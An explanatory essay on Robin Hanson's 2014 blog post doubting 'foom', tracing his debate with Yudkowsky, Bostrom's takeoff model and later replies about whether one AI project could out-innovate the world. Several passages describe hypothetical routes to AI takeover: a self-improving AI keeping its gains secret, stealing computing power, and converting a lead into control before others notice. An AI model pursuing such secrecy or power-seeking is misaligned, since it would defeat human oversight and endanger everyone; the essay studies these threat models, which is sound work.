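# Robin Hanson's "I Still Don't Get Foom": the 2014 case against a sudden local AI takeover, and what became of it

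## The dispute before the post, 2008 to 2014

"I Still Don't Get Foom" is a blog post that the American economist Robin Hanson published in July 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hanson asks how a single AI project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, could within weeks become better at innovation than the rest of the world put together, and so take over the world. He accepts that machines will probably outdo people at nearly every mental task some day, and that the world economy may then grow much faster, but he doubts that one project could achieve this alone.

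The dispute began in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky then shared. Hanson taught at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had founded to make sure that advanced AI would be safe. Their posts from the debate fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

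"Foom" is slang for a local explosion, in which one AI project that starts small becomes more powerful than everyone else combined within hours to months. A "takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People mostly argue about its speed, and *AI Takeoff*, a short reference entry, distinguishes soft takeoffs, which last years or decades, from hard ones. Speed doesn't determine whether a takeoff is local, with one project pulling away from the rest, or global, with the whole industry or economy speeding up together. Even a global takeoff could happen within a year if every firm advanced at once.

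### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not to arrive within a century, and both expected its impact to be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

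Hanson began with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool finds a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It keeps its main improvements secret and repeats the cycle until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen what was coming about as clearly as anyone could, but he still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. His tools had not made his team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and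 that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong kind of loop. He started from "optimisation", meaning the ability to hit a small target in a huge space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce something that drives, so whatever produced the car has a lot of optimisation power. Natural selection has some, and human engineers have more. In both cases, he argued, the products improve while the process behind them stays nearly fixed. Cats grew more complex without redesigning natural selection. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with the same brain the first farmers had, and Engelbart's mouse did not change his colleagues' brains. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would have no such fixed part, and each improvement could make it better at finding the next, a process called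 recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a graph folded in on itself. A wheelbarrow pushed at constant speed has position $x = ct$, which is a straight line when plotted against time. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already covered, so that $dx/dt = kx$, its position is $x = x_0 e^{kt}$, an exponential. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI's curve to be either flat or explosive, depending on whether the AI had passed some threshold. Below the threshold, it would make little progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

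In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from November 2008, Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grows depends on $k$, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. At 0.9994 the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. A pile with 57 layers of uranium and graphite therefore behaved very differently from one with 56. The example shows well how a series of small additions can cross a hidden threshold, but it is no evidence that AI has one. Yudkowsky granted that the analogy was inexact, since a program has to find a new improvement each time, while the pile repeats the same reaction.

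Hanson did not find the mathematics persuasive. A model of two quantities that speed each other up will go to infinity if it leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. Real economies contain dozens of such loops, and they nearly always add up to ordinary exponential growth. He counted only three sudden, lasting jumps in overall growth rates in the past few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In *Foom Debate, Again*, from February 2013, he concluded that such jumps are very rare, that each of the three spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that all three seem mainly due to better ways of sharing innovations. An AI's power to redesign itself would be a new factor in growth, but dozens of earlier new factors had not caused such a jump.

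Three cases are a small sample, and Hanson himself called the evidence weak. Still, it led him to think another jump was plausible within a century. He expected such a jump to take a few years at most and leave a world economy with a doubling time of between a week and a month, so he was never arguing for slow change.

By December 2008, Hanson had narrowed the dispute to what makes an AI good. He distinguished a system's content, its mass of small modular features, from its architecture, the overall design that organises them. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share both content and common standards, he argued, the whole sector might grow very fast, but it is hard to see one project getting far ahead. To do so, it would need a series of powerful architectural insights that nobody else had. In Hanson's example, twenty insights each double a system's power, multiplying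 it by $2^{20}$, or about a million. But the world then held about seven billion people, so an AI that began at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to match them all, and the AI in Hanson's example begins lower.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is mostly architecture. In his view, intelligence is the ability to learn many things, and knowing many things is a by-product. He also objected to the timeline Hanson attributed to him. He expected an AI to need some years of work to reach the critical point, then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it mastered molecular nanotechnology, and to improve further after that. He said a two-year foom would serve his argument as well as a one-week foom. Hanson replied that if it took two years, the world might notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for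 two years is difficult but not unheard of.

### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky's evidence that design matters so much came from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two separated only a few million years ago, share about 95% of their genetic material by his figure, and have most of their brain structures in common, yet humans build machines and run the planet. In *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 dialogue set before human civilisation, a sceptic reasons that chimpanzees must be 95% as good as hominids at trading ideas, and so will keep pace. They did not, which suggests that a small improvement in a brain can enormously increase what it can do. Yudkowsky's guess at the cause, which he called unoriginal, was that modelling other minds helped hominids to model themselves, that this led by steps to language, and that language brought politics, which rewarded cleverness still further.

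Hanson gave his fullest answer in 2011, when he argued that the key human advantage was the ability to accumulate innovations through culture. Language made culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He argued that culture brings little benefit until it has enough support and a great deal after that, which could explain the gulf between the species without a large architectural advance.

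I think it is fair to say that this only half answers the point.

 

Even on Hanson's account, a modest difference between two kinds of brain took one species over a threshold that its cousins never crossed. His reply is stronger on the question of who gains. One comment under *Surprised by Brains* noted that useful genes could not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, whereas innovations have always spread among humans by imitation and talk. The outcome for AI therefore depends on whether improvements to an AI spread more like genes or ideas. Another commenter objected that no human could install a better cortical algorithm ready-made. That is true of humans, but a rival AI might install one easily.

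Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45–40 before the debate and Hanson 33–32 afterward. In 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange as a free e-book. An economist who announced the book at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in many places.

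### Returns on reinvested thought

The same year, Yudkowsky tried to restate his case in terms an economist could test. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes the size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment as its central question. When an AI uses its thinking to get better algorithms or more hardware, how much better can it then think, and does the gain shrink or grow on the next round? Yudkowsky borrowed $k$, the neutron multiplication factor, from nuclear physics and sketched three answers.

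If $k$ is below one, the process dies out. Suppose that each equal step in performance takes exponentially more effort, so that an amount of work $w$ produces an improvement of only $\log(w)$. Reinvesting that improvement gives $\log(w + \log(w))$, and so on. With $w = 1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, the total improvement is 6.908 after the first round and 6.915 after the second, and later rounds add almost nothing.

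If $k$ is slightly above one, the result is what Yudkowsky called combustion. AI adds to growth much as human researchers do now, and no single system contributes more than a small fraction of total progress. The economy's doubling time shortens gradually to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

An explosion requires $k$ well above one and a short cycle. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. By the time the quick gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins and use them to develop its own manufacturing technology.

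Yudkowsky leaned towards the explosion, largely because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He called that summary incredibly oversimplified. The evidence also comes from natural selection, and the returns to an AI rewriting code might be quite different. He presented the subject as an open problem and did not estimate $k$.

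He raised a difficulty for his own side on locality. If knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the leading country should have left all the others behind. He answered that this hasn't happened because knowledge spreads between countries. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. Hominids did leave chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements stayed in the hominid line.

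Yudkowsky built two extreme cases from this contrast. A takeoff is likely to be local if there are few leading projects, if they keep their research secret, and if their designs differ so much that one AI cannot use another's improvements. It is likely to be global if there are many projects with similar designs, and if selling an innovation to thousands of other AIs pays better than hoarding it. The two cases differ in what Hanson calls leakage, the spread of one team's advances to its rivals.

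Yudkowsky still expected a local explosion, mainly because he expected high returns, which can turn a small lead into a decisive one. A rival seven days behind might as well be a century behind if the leader reaches superintelligence during that week. At the 2011 debate Hanson had partly agreed, accepting that faster self-improvement makes a local outcome more likely if all other speeds stay constant. But he insisted on comparing the speed of self-improvement with the speed of everyone else, because a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

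Yudkowsky made a concession too. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, had moved him significantly towards thinking a global takeoff "not completely unthinkable". The prospect did not comfort him, because AIs that traded improvements among themselves could still leave humans out.

### Bostrom's model

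Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the following year. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed it as an exploration of future AI and the risks it may pose to human civilisation. Its account of takeoff rests on one equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is a system's intelligence, $O$ is optimisation power (the effort put into improving the system), and $R$ is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Intelligence rises quickly when effort is high and resistance is low.

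At first the effort comes from human researchers. Then the system reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, beyond which its own actions drive most of its further improvement. From there $O$ grows with $I$, and how fast intelligence grows depends on $R$. Suppose $O$ is proportional to $I$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ rises in proportion to $I$, the increases in $O$ and $R$ cancel, and intelligence grows only linearly despite the feedback loop. If $R$ falls in proportion to $1/I$, then $dI/dt \propto I^2$, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

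Bostrom thought that during the takeoff optimisation power would probably increase and recalcitrance would probably fall. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the chapter, called this one of the most controversial arguments in the book. Its author set out the steps semi-formally and did not think they held. The equation identifies which quantities to argue about, but it settles little, since nobody had measured either of them.

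Bostrom measured takeoff against two fixed levels of capability. The human baseline is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technology now available in developed countries. The civilisation baseline is the combined capability of all present-day humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

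Bostrom based his expectation of a single winner on comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between competing projects. He estimated the gap from technologies such as nuclear weapons and rockets, which different countries mastered years or decades apart. If the takeoff lasted only days or months, the leader would finish before the runner-up had begun. It would then hold what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to stop anyone from catching up. He allowed that extensive collaboration beforehand could change this outcome. Without it, he expected the leading project to become a "singleton", a single decision-making power with no rival in the world.

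## What the July 2014 post argues

Hanson asked where the leading project in Bostrom's account would get its advantage. On Bostrom's graph, the human and civilisation baselines are flat lines, and the project's curve rises through both. But the human baseline includes the tools people can buy, including all software on sale. Hanson inferred that the lines stay flat only if the project shares none of its innovations and everyone else's tools barely improve in the meantime. To cross the upper line within weeks, the project would have to become better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying as hard as it can.

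Hanson did not number the steps of his argument, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task.
2. This ability rests on many modules, parts of a brain or program that each do one kind of task well. A system that is good at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of them, and so does a system that is good at innovating across that range.
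3. The architecture that organises the modules usually matters much less than getting a lot of detail right.
4. Most gains in software have to wait for cheaper hardware, which everyone gets.
5. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this feedback gives a project no lead if it works about equally well outside the project.
6. A project that keeps its improvements secret stops others from building on them, but it also loses the revenue it could have used to grow.

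Hanson concluded that one small project could not plausibly out-innovate the rest of the world, and so could not outgrow it.

This conclusion depends on the claims about modules, architecture and feedback, and if one of them is wrong, so are the others. If one discovery could improve thousands of modules at once, the team that made it would get feedback that nobody else had. Hanson's definition of intelligence matters less, since someone could accept the definition and still believe that a single learning method would raise the whole average. Hanson could also be wrong about hardware and still be right in his conclusion, as long as software improves through many small ideas from many places.

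### How fast the project would have to grow

A simple model shows what the feedback claim does. Suppose the rest of the world, $W$, grows at a rate $s$, and the project, $P$, grows at $s + d$, where $d$ is the extra growth that only the project has. Then

$$\frac{P(t)}{W(t)} = \frac{P_0}{W_0}\,e^{dt}$$

and $s$ has dropped out. Feedback that speeds everyone up may transform the world, but the project gains on the world only through $d$. There is a complication, because faster feedback may also multiply an edge that the project already has. If growth rates of 12% and 10% a year both rise tenfold, the gap between them goes from 2 points to 20. The world then doubles ten times as often too, so the project gains no more per world doubling than before.

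An invented example gives an idea of how large $d$ would have to be. A project spends $1 billion a year in a world economy of $80 trillion. The project is 80,000 times smaller, so it needs about 16 more doublings than the world to match it. To do that in four weeks, it must double every 1.7 days. Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at fifteen years, so the project would be growing about 3,200 times as fast. Over two years, which Yudkowsky had said would suit his argument equally well, the project would have to double about every 45 days, or about 120 times as fast as the world.

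Spending is a crude measure of power, and a project might defeat the world without matching its output, for instance by stealing. In 2014 Hanson considered only innovation. He had added theft by 2016, in his book *The Age of Em*, and he included it again in a 2017 post, which appears with the 2014 post in *Our Future*, a collection of his blog posts. In both later versions, the AI takes over by becoming vastly better than everyone else at some mix of innovating and stealing, while the whole world works to protect itself. An AI good enough at breaking into other people's computers could get through several doublings without inventing much, and the 2014 argument doesn't rule this out.

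Leakage makes the project's task much harder. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the project improves by 40% a month and the rest of the world doesn't improve except through leakage. With no leakage, the project catches up with the world in about 34 months. If its rivals obtain nine tenths of each gain, they improve by 36% a month, so the project gains on them by only about 3% a month ($1.40/1.36 \approx 1.03$). At that rate, it would need more than thirty years to catch up.

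Secrecy would reduce the leakage. Hanson replies that it would also reduce revenue, which seems to be the weakest step in his argument. A government can pay for a project that sells nothing, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. A company can also sell the use of its software while keeping the code on its own servers, but this gives its customers a better tool for their own innovation, so some of the advantage still leaks out.

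Hanson put more emphasis on trade two years later, in an interview with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (*A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, 2016). He said that early humans could gain a decisive advantage because other species could neither copy their innovations nor complement them through trade. Since then, innovators have usually gained a significant advantage but not a decisive one. His example was the Industrial Revolution, when Europeans were generally better than others at producing new knowledge but still needed to trade, so their innovations spread. The example is awkward because European states conquered a large part of the world in those centuries, though several states shared in the conquest and it took generations. Hanson concluded that a hard takeoff requires an AI that can reach its goals without trading or cooperating with anyone.

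### Modules and architecture

The post describes the human brain as full of useful, well-honed modules, which differ from those of other primates just enough to let people pass innovations on through culture. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and it can seem to be a single power that an engineer might increase. Hanson answered that *g* would appear even if the modules varied independently, because most tasks use many of them. For example, if two tasks each draw equally on 100 modules and share 50 of them, people's scores on the two tasks will have a correlation of 0.5, although no module affects any other. Correlated scores are therefore compatible with modules, but they aren't evidence for them, since a single general faculty would produce the same pattern.

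If there are thousands of modules, improving any one of them does little for the whole. If a job spends equal time in each of 1,000 modules, making one instantaneous saves 0.1% of the time. Halving the total would mean eliminating 500 modules or doubling the speed of all of them. The calculation changes if one module can improve the others, a possibility Open Philanthropy staff raised with Hanson in 2016. They found it plausible that a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to do better in many areas. In their view, the finished system might be very complicated, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced that complexity.

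Hanson did not think a team could usefully specialise in innovation or intelligence in general, or find much useful new theory about either. He argued that to be much better at learning, the team would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small project. He offered no evidence for the hundreds of kinds of learning, or for the thousands of modules. Both numbers are estimates of how complicated a capable mind must be, and much of the disagreement depends on them.

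Hanson's evidence about architecture came from his own experience. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher, at Lockheed and NASA according to his author biography, Google Play's *Robin Hanson*. In that time he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another, and he saw researchers mostly rediscover variations on what others had found before. But those years ended two decades before the post, before deep learning took off. They show that the choice among architectures people had tried by the early 1990s made little difference, but they can't show much about designs nobody had tried.

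In 2008 Hanson had also cited the experience of Douglas Lenat, who built the self-improving program Eurisko and came to think that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat then started Cyc, a huge store of knowledge that people entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's view reasonable and expected AIs to make use of Cyc well before they could make use of ordinary human writing. Large language models instead learned mainly from ordinary writing.

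The claim about hardware has better data behind it. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Hanson found this similarity odd, because huge companies make chips, while algorithms come from many small groups who watch and copy one another. He favoured the explanation that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but most have to wait until computers are fast enough to explore them. If so, an AI that was clever at inventing algorithms would soon be limited by computer speed, like everyone else.

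That is an inference from two similar growth rates, and something else could have caused both. The rates also weren't always so similar. On one production-planning problem, algorithms improved about 43,000-fold in fifteen years while processors became about 1,000 times faster. And cheap hardware helps everyone equally only if they can all afford the same amount of it. Hanson probably gets more support from Grace's finding that the improvements tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves, which left few big jumps for one team to keep to itself.

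### The blacksmith

Hanson also compared superintelligence to industry. He described someone in the year 1000 who knows that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming, and that it involves iron and coal, but doesn't understand what it is. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry, carries it into the city square and orders everyone to bow down before it. In fact, industry is spread across thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson thought superintelligence was similar, because if intelligence is just a name for being good at many tasks by using many modules, there is no one place to improve it.

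Hanson had told versions of this joke before, two of which appear in *Our Future*. In 2010 he imagined geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, use it to design a city worth trillions, and spend the proceeds on a war machine. In 2011 he imagined a person with a theory of "betterness" who uses it to become better at everything, including the theory. Both are funny because nobody expects to find such theories. They are good warnings against assuming that one word must stand for one thing, but they give no reason to think that intelligence is more like a city than like, say, flight.

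*The Age of Em* gives fifteen reasons for doubting a local intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Several concern research in general. Hanson wrote that society may underfund research but not vastly, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. These points fill a gap in the 2014 post, because a small, clever team could race ahead if the world had left many great discoveries easy to find, and Hanson was denying that it had. One reader complained that the works Hanson cited did not support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

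### "Irreducible Detail"

Within six weeks of the post, Hanson published a follow-up, *Irreducible Detail*, which gives a more general reason to doubt that there is an undiscovered theory of intelligence. He argued that some of the best theories imply limits on what general theories can predict, even though people keep finding better ones, and he gave five examples.

In thermodynamics, the entropy of a system makes its exact state hard to learn, and no future theory will make it easier. In finance, predicting the returns on particular assets would be worth so much that few people can do it. In cryptography, there seems to be no general way to break all codes, so a codebreaker has to know a lot about specific codes and their weaknesses. Economists can explain how innovation contributes to growth, but they don't expect any cheap theory to reveal the details of most innovations well in advance,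 because people would already be profiting from it. In an ecosystem, natural selection fits many details to other details, so a biologist has to know those other details to make predictions.

Hanson then added intelligence to the list. Brains and ordinary software are both smart, he argued, because they contain many powerful tools that work well in our universe but would not work in every possible one. Firms already compete to improve software, and most of the remaining ways to make a module better would cost more than they earned. If most of the value lies in accumulating expensive parts, there may be no powerful general theory that would give its first discoverer an overwhelming advantage. Hanson called this his main reason for doubting foom.

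The five examples do not all support the sixth equally well. A reader pointed out that they mix two kinds of limit. Thermodynamics sets a fixed limit, while a market changes in response to each new theory and becomes unpredictable again. Intelligence has no known law like the second law of thermodynamics, so Hanson's case has to rest on something closer to the market examples. In those, he reasons that many people cannot have a hugely valuable ability at once, but foom needs only one project to have it. Even if there is a limit, humans may be nowhere near it. Hanson still has his observation that brains and programs, as far as anyone had seen, got their power from many specialised parts. That was decent evidence in 2014, but it is much weaker than the comparison with entropy suggests.

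People now often describe the argument using the words "content" and "lumpiness", but neither word appears in the 2014 post or this follow-up. "Content" comes from the 2008 debate, and in 2014 Hanson wrote of modules and detail. "Lumpiness", meaning how far progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones, comes from his other writing on innovation.

### What Hanson grants

As in 2008, Hanson accepted that machines might one day outdo people at nearly everything and greatly speed up economic growth. He also accepted that the growth might be uneven, but he found it implausible that it would be so uneven that one project could overtake everybody else.

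Hanson also conceded that a project might make a sudden gain with "ems", or whole-brain emulations, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. An em that almost works isn't very useful, so the gain might come all at once when the project got its first one fully working. The project would be moving a lot of intelligence from people into machines without having to invent it. Hanson set this case aside because Bostrom thought it fairly likely that ordinary software would get there before ems, and expected a software explosion later even if ems came first. The concession shows that Hanson accepted sudden jumps in principle but doubted them where a system could become useful one part at a time.

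The post also mentions in passing that software may rival human abilities "in centuries", and links the word to Hanson's earlier *AI Progress Estimate*. There he guessed that AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He asked other researchers he met the same question, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and only one person on the list had seen any acceleration. These were only a handful of conversations, and AI has since advanced far faster than the extrapolation implied. Hanson was slow to change his mind. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put human-level AI at least a century away. This mistake does not undermine his argument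 about locality, which is about one project's speed relative to everyone else's and does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

Hanson ended the post by asking what he was missing. In November 2014 he added a note praising Bostrom's analysis of what foom would lead to and how people might respond. But he complained that Bostrom mentioned a few factors that might make foom more or less likely, gave no argument for expecting it, and assumed that readers found it likely enough to be worth the detail. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom did argue that optimisation power would rise during a takeoff while recalcitrance fell. But Bostrom's equation describes the progress of a single system, and includes the rest of the world only as a source of help in improving that system. Hanson had asked how the system could outpace a world that was improving too.

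## Replies to the post and the AlphaGo Zero dispute

For years, readers kept answering Hanson's question about what he was missing. Yudkowsky does not seem to have replied to the post directly. He returned to the dispute in 2016 and 2017, after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built programs that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

### What readers thought Hanson had missed

One reader wrote that Hanson would be basically right if, as he claimed, a much better learner had to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. But the reader suggested that intelligence might have a simple core, such as a learning algorithm that works on nearly anything, plus a general trick for applying it to new subjects. Improving the core would then improve every module at once, and the system might suddenly become much more capable.

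Even with a simple core, an explosion would be local only if the core improved in a few big steps and the leading team kept it secret. Developers might instead find a long series of slightly better versions, and secrecy could be difficult because one employee can take a simple idea to a rival more easily than thousands of well-honed parts. In 2014 nobody knew whether such a core existed, though large language models have since provided some evidence.

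Another commenter asked how many copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, would match the rest of the world in AI development, and guessed fewer than ten, possibly one. To check this, the commenter imagined von Neumann competing with the rest of the Manhattan Project. It seemed absurd to the commenter that he could beat all the other geniuses alone, but less absurd if he had the project's money and ordinary staff. Ten von Neumanns seemed almost certain to beat fifty other world-class scientists.

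Hanson's later writing implies a much higher number, since he denied that a few geniuses produce most research progress. Nobody has measured it, but it may matter less than it seems, because software is easy to copy. If the rest of the field has 10,000 researchers and one von Neumann does the work of 1,000, ten copies match the field. If he does the work of 20, it takes 500 copies, which a well-funded project might also be able to run.

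The commenter went on to ask whether one team would have von Neumanns while everyone else had only the equivalents of Edward Teller or Richard Feynman. This question is closer to Hanson's actual objection. If a rival's AI is half as productive, the rival can make up much of the difference by running twice as many copies, at least on work that divides up easily. The commenter also compared the AI only with the AI industry. A project that beat the industry would have an enormous advantage, but it would still have to turn that advantage into power over everyone else.

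A different objection was that a general intelligence doesn't need a module for every task. Someone who wants an address can look in a phone book instead of keeping a database in their head. This is a good reason to think a project could get by with fewer modules of its own, but it doesn't explain how the project would get ahead, since its rivals can use the same outside resources.

One commenter argued that fast change usually comes from seeing existing things differently, and that an AI good at such reframing might change the world in weeks without building much. The commenter's examples were Ignaz Semmelweis, who reduced deaths in childbirth by getting doctors to wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean, who transformed trade by making the container the unit of shipping. But these examples support Hanson's view better. Neither man gained power over everybody else, most of Semmelweis's colleagues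 rejected his advice, and container shipping took a couple of decades to spread because ports, ships and lorries all had to change.

The longest comment pictured a superintelligence's knowledge as a sphere that gains new models of reality at its surface. Its author thought the volume would grow exponentially even if the surface moved outwards at a constant speed. This is a mistake. A sphere whose radius starts at $r_0$ and grows at speed $c$ has the volume

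$$V(t) = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi\,(r_0 + ct)^3$$

so it grows with the cube of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. For exponential growth, the surface would have to speed up in proportion to the radius, and the comment gave no reason why it should.

### Evidence about takeoff speed

In *AGI Foom* (2014), published in the same month as Hanson's post, the investor Peter McCluskey compared many kinds of past progress because he distrusted forecasts that depend on a single model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of a human mind.) For each kind of progress, he asked whether it came from a few big insights or many small ones, and whether the returns to effort were falling.

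McCluskey thought data compression was the best comparison. To compress a file, a program has to find patterns in it, and some AI researchers regard this as a large part of intelligence. On the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files, results improved by 20% over the first seven years (about 3% a year) but by less than 2% over the four years between the last two entries (about half a percent a year). McCluskey took this as clear evidence against increasing returns. But every file has a minimum compressed size, so gains have to shrink as programs approach it, no matter how clever they become. Intelligence may not have a limit anywhere near the human level, which makes the comparison weaker than he thought.

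McCluskey's other evidence was mixed. Average IQ scores rose steadily during the twentieth century, which suggested many small changes. Grace's survey of algorithms included programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Their running time fell by 19% a year across competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011, with increasing returns. Chess programs improved more erratically than hardware, so their progress probably came from fewer and bigger insights, though none was large compared with fifty years of improvement. McCluskey concluded that takeoff would probably be neither very fast nor very slow, but he expected a one-time shift to faster growth when software reached the human level.

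He disagreed with Bostrom about whether there would be a single winner, almost entirely because he expected a slower takeoff. On takeover, he argued that if an AI's abilities improve unevenly, whether quickly or slowly, it will still have weaknesses that people or narrower programs can exploit even after it is better than humans on average.

Bostrom had described one way that progress might suddenly speed up. Suppose a system can use either a collection of specialised techniques, with performance $S$, or a general reasoner, with performance $G$. Its overall performance is the better of the two:

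$$P(t) = \max\bigl(S(t),\,G(t)\bigr)$$

If $G$ starts lower but grows faster, nobody notices it until it overtakes $S$, and then the whole system starts to improve at the faster rate. McCluskey doubted this because general-purpose software seemed to him harder to speed up than special-purpose software. A commenter on the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* objected that the model shows how people could overlook fast progress but doesn't explain why the progress would be fast.

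Another comment there judged Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet or buying a lot more hardware. The commenter objected that developers would probably have used up both on the way to human level. An AI that could read extremely fast would already have read most of the internet while it was still fairly stupid, which is roughly what happened with language models. One participant replied that weaker AIs might be unable to read at all, but admitted that the sudden arrival of the ability would then need an explanation.

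Without these one-off gains, a fast takeoff depends on a huge increase in effort on the project. The commenter accepted that a promising project would attract more people and money, but this happens all the time without projects growing to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom had not said how large the increase would be, or how much of it the AI would need to supply before it drove most of its own progress.

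*Superintelligence 6* gave an example of how far away that point might be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Even if every later improvement helped as much, Google would need nearly 1,400 of them to double the speed at which it makes improvements. The feedback would become strong only if Google's products did most of its employees' work. This is a useful way to think about AI research too, because the feedback there depends on how much of the work the AI can do.

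The post also questioned whether more effort produces much more progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but several measures of the technology's progress hardly seemed to respond. This is only one example, and money may take years to have an effect, but it shows that Bostrom needed evidence for this step in his argument.

### Hanson's restatements

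In the passage of *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduced, Hanson also compared the local explosion to a comic-book plot. In that plot, a lone genius builds a genius AI, which hides in its laboratory, makes itself even cleverer, invents superweapons and takes over the world. The joke is unfair to Yudkowsky's argument about returns on reinvested thought, but the plot does depend on powerful design ideas that nobody else has, as Hanson had said in 2008.

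Some people also took human biases as a sign that a better-designed mind could easily beat ours. Hanson replied that many biases are useful adaptations to a complicated social life, and that very smart AIs would have plenty of their own. He added that humans are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors. This shows that human minds are less general than they seem, but it also suggests that machines have a lot of room to do better, as calculators did with arithmetic.

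J. Storrs Hall, who had written an earlier book on AI, agreed with Hanson in a comment on Muehlhauser's page but expected a different kind of feedback. Once AI visibly worked, money and talented people would pour in, and their results would attract still more. Hall compared this to aviation, where almost nobody invested before 1910, but by the end of the 1920s Pan American was running scheduled international flights. Feedback of this kind speeds up a whole industry, so takeoff could be fast without being local.

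In August 2017 Hanson described the local explosion again and added a second way it could happen. Instead of finding new design ideas, the AI might reach a natural threshold or an economy of scale, beyond which a larger system is far more capable than its size would suggest. This addition is significant because most of his 2014 arguments don't rule out a threshold that a team could cross just by building something bigger. However, a rival with enough hardware could cross it too, so the leader would have to turn its lead into control before anyone else caught up.

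In 2017, Hanson mainly wanted to say who should worry about AI. He compared advanced AIs to firms, cities and nations, which are already more powerful than any individual and in some ways smarter. Their owners have good reasons to control them, and everyone else relies on law, competition, social norms and politics. These methods sometimes fail, but no organisation has destroyed the world. They might not work against an AI that suddenly became stronger than everyone else combined. Hanson therefore argued that foom was the main reason for society as a whole to work on AI risk now. The only other reason he gave was a wish for the present generation to control all future ones, which he thought would be very hard and not obviously worth doing.

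Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, replied in 2019 with four reasons that do not require foom:

- Property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AIs, even if many AIs advance together.
- Building an AI that shares human values is an extra cost, so AIs without those values may arrive first and outcompete the others.
- AIs may take over the economy gradually by their own standards but quickly by ours, and leave human values with little influence even if property rights hold.
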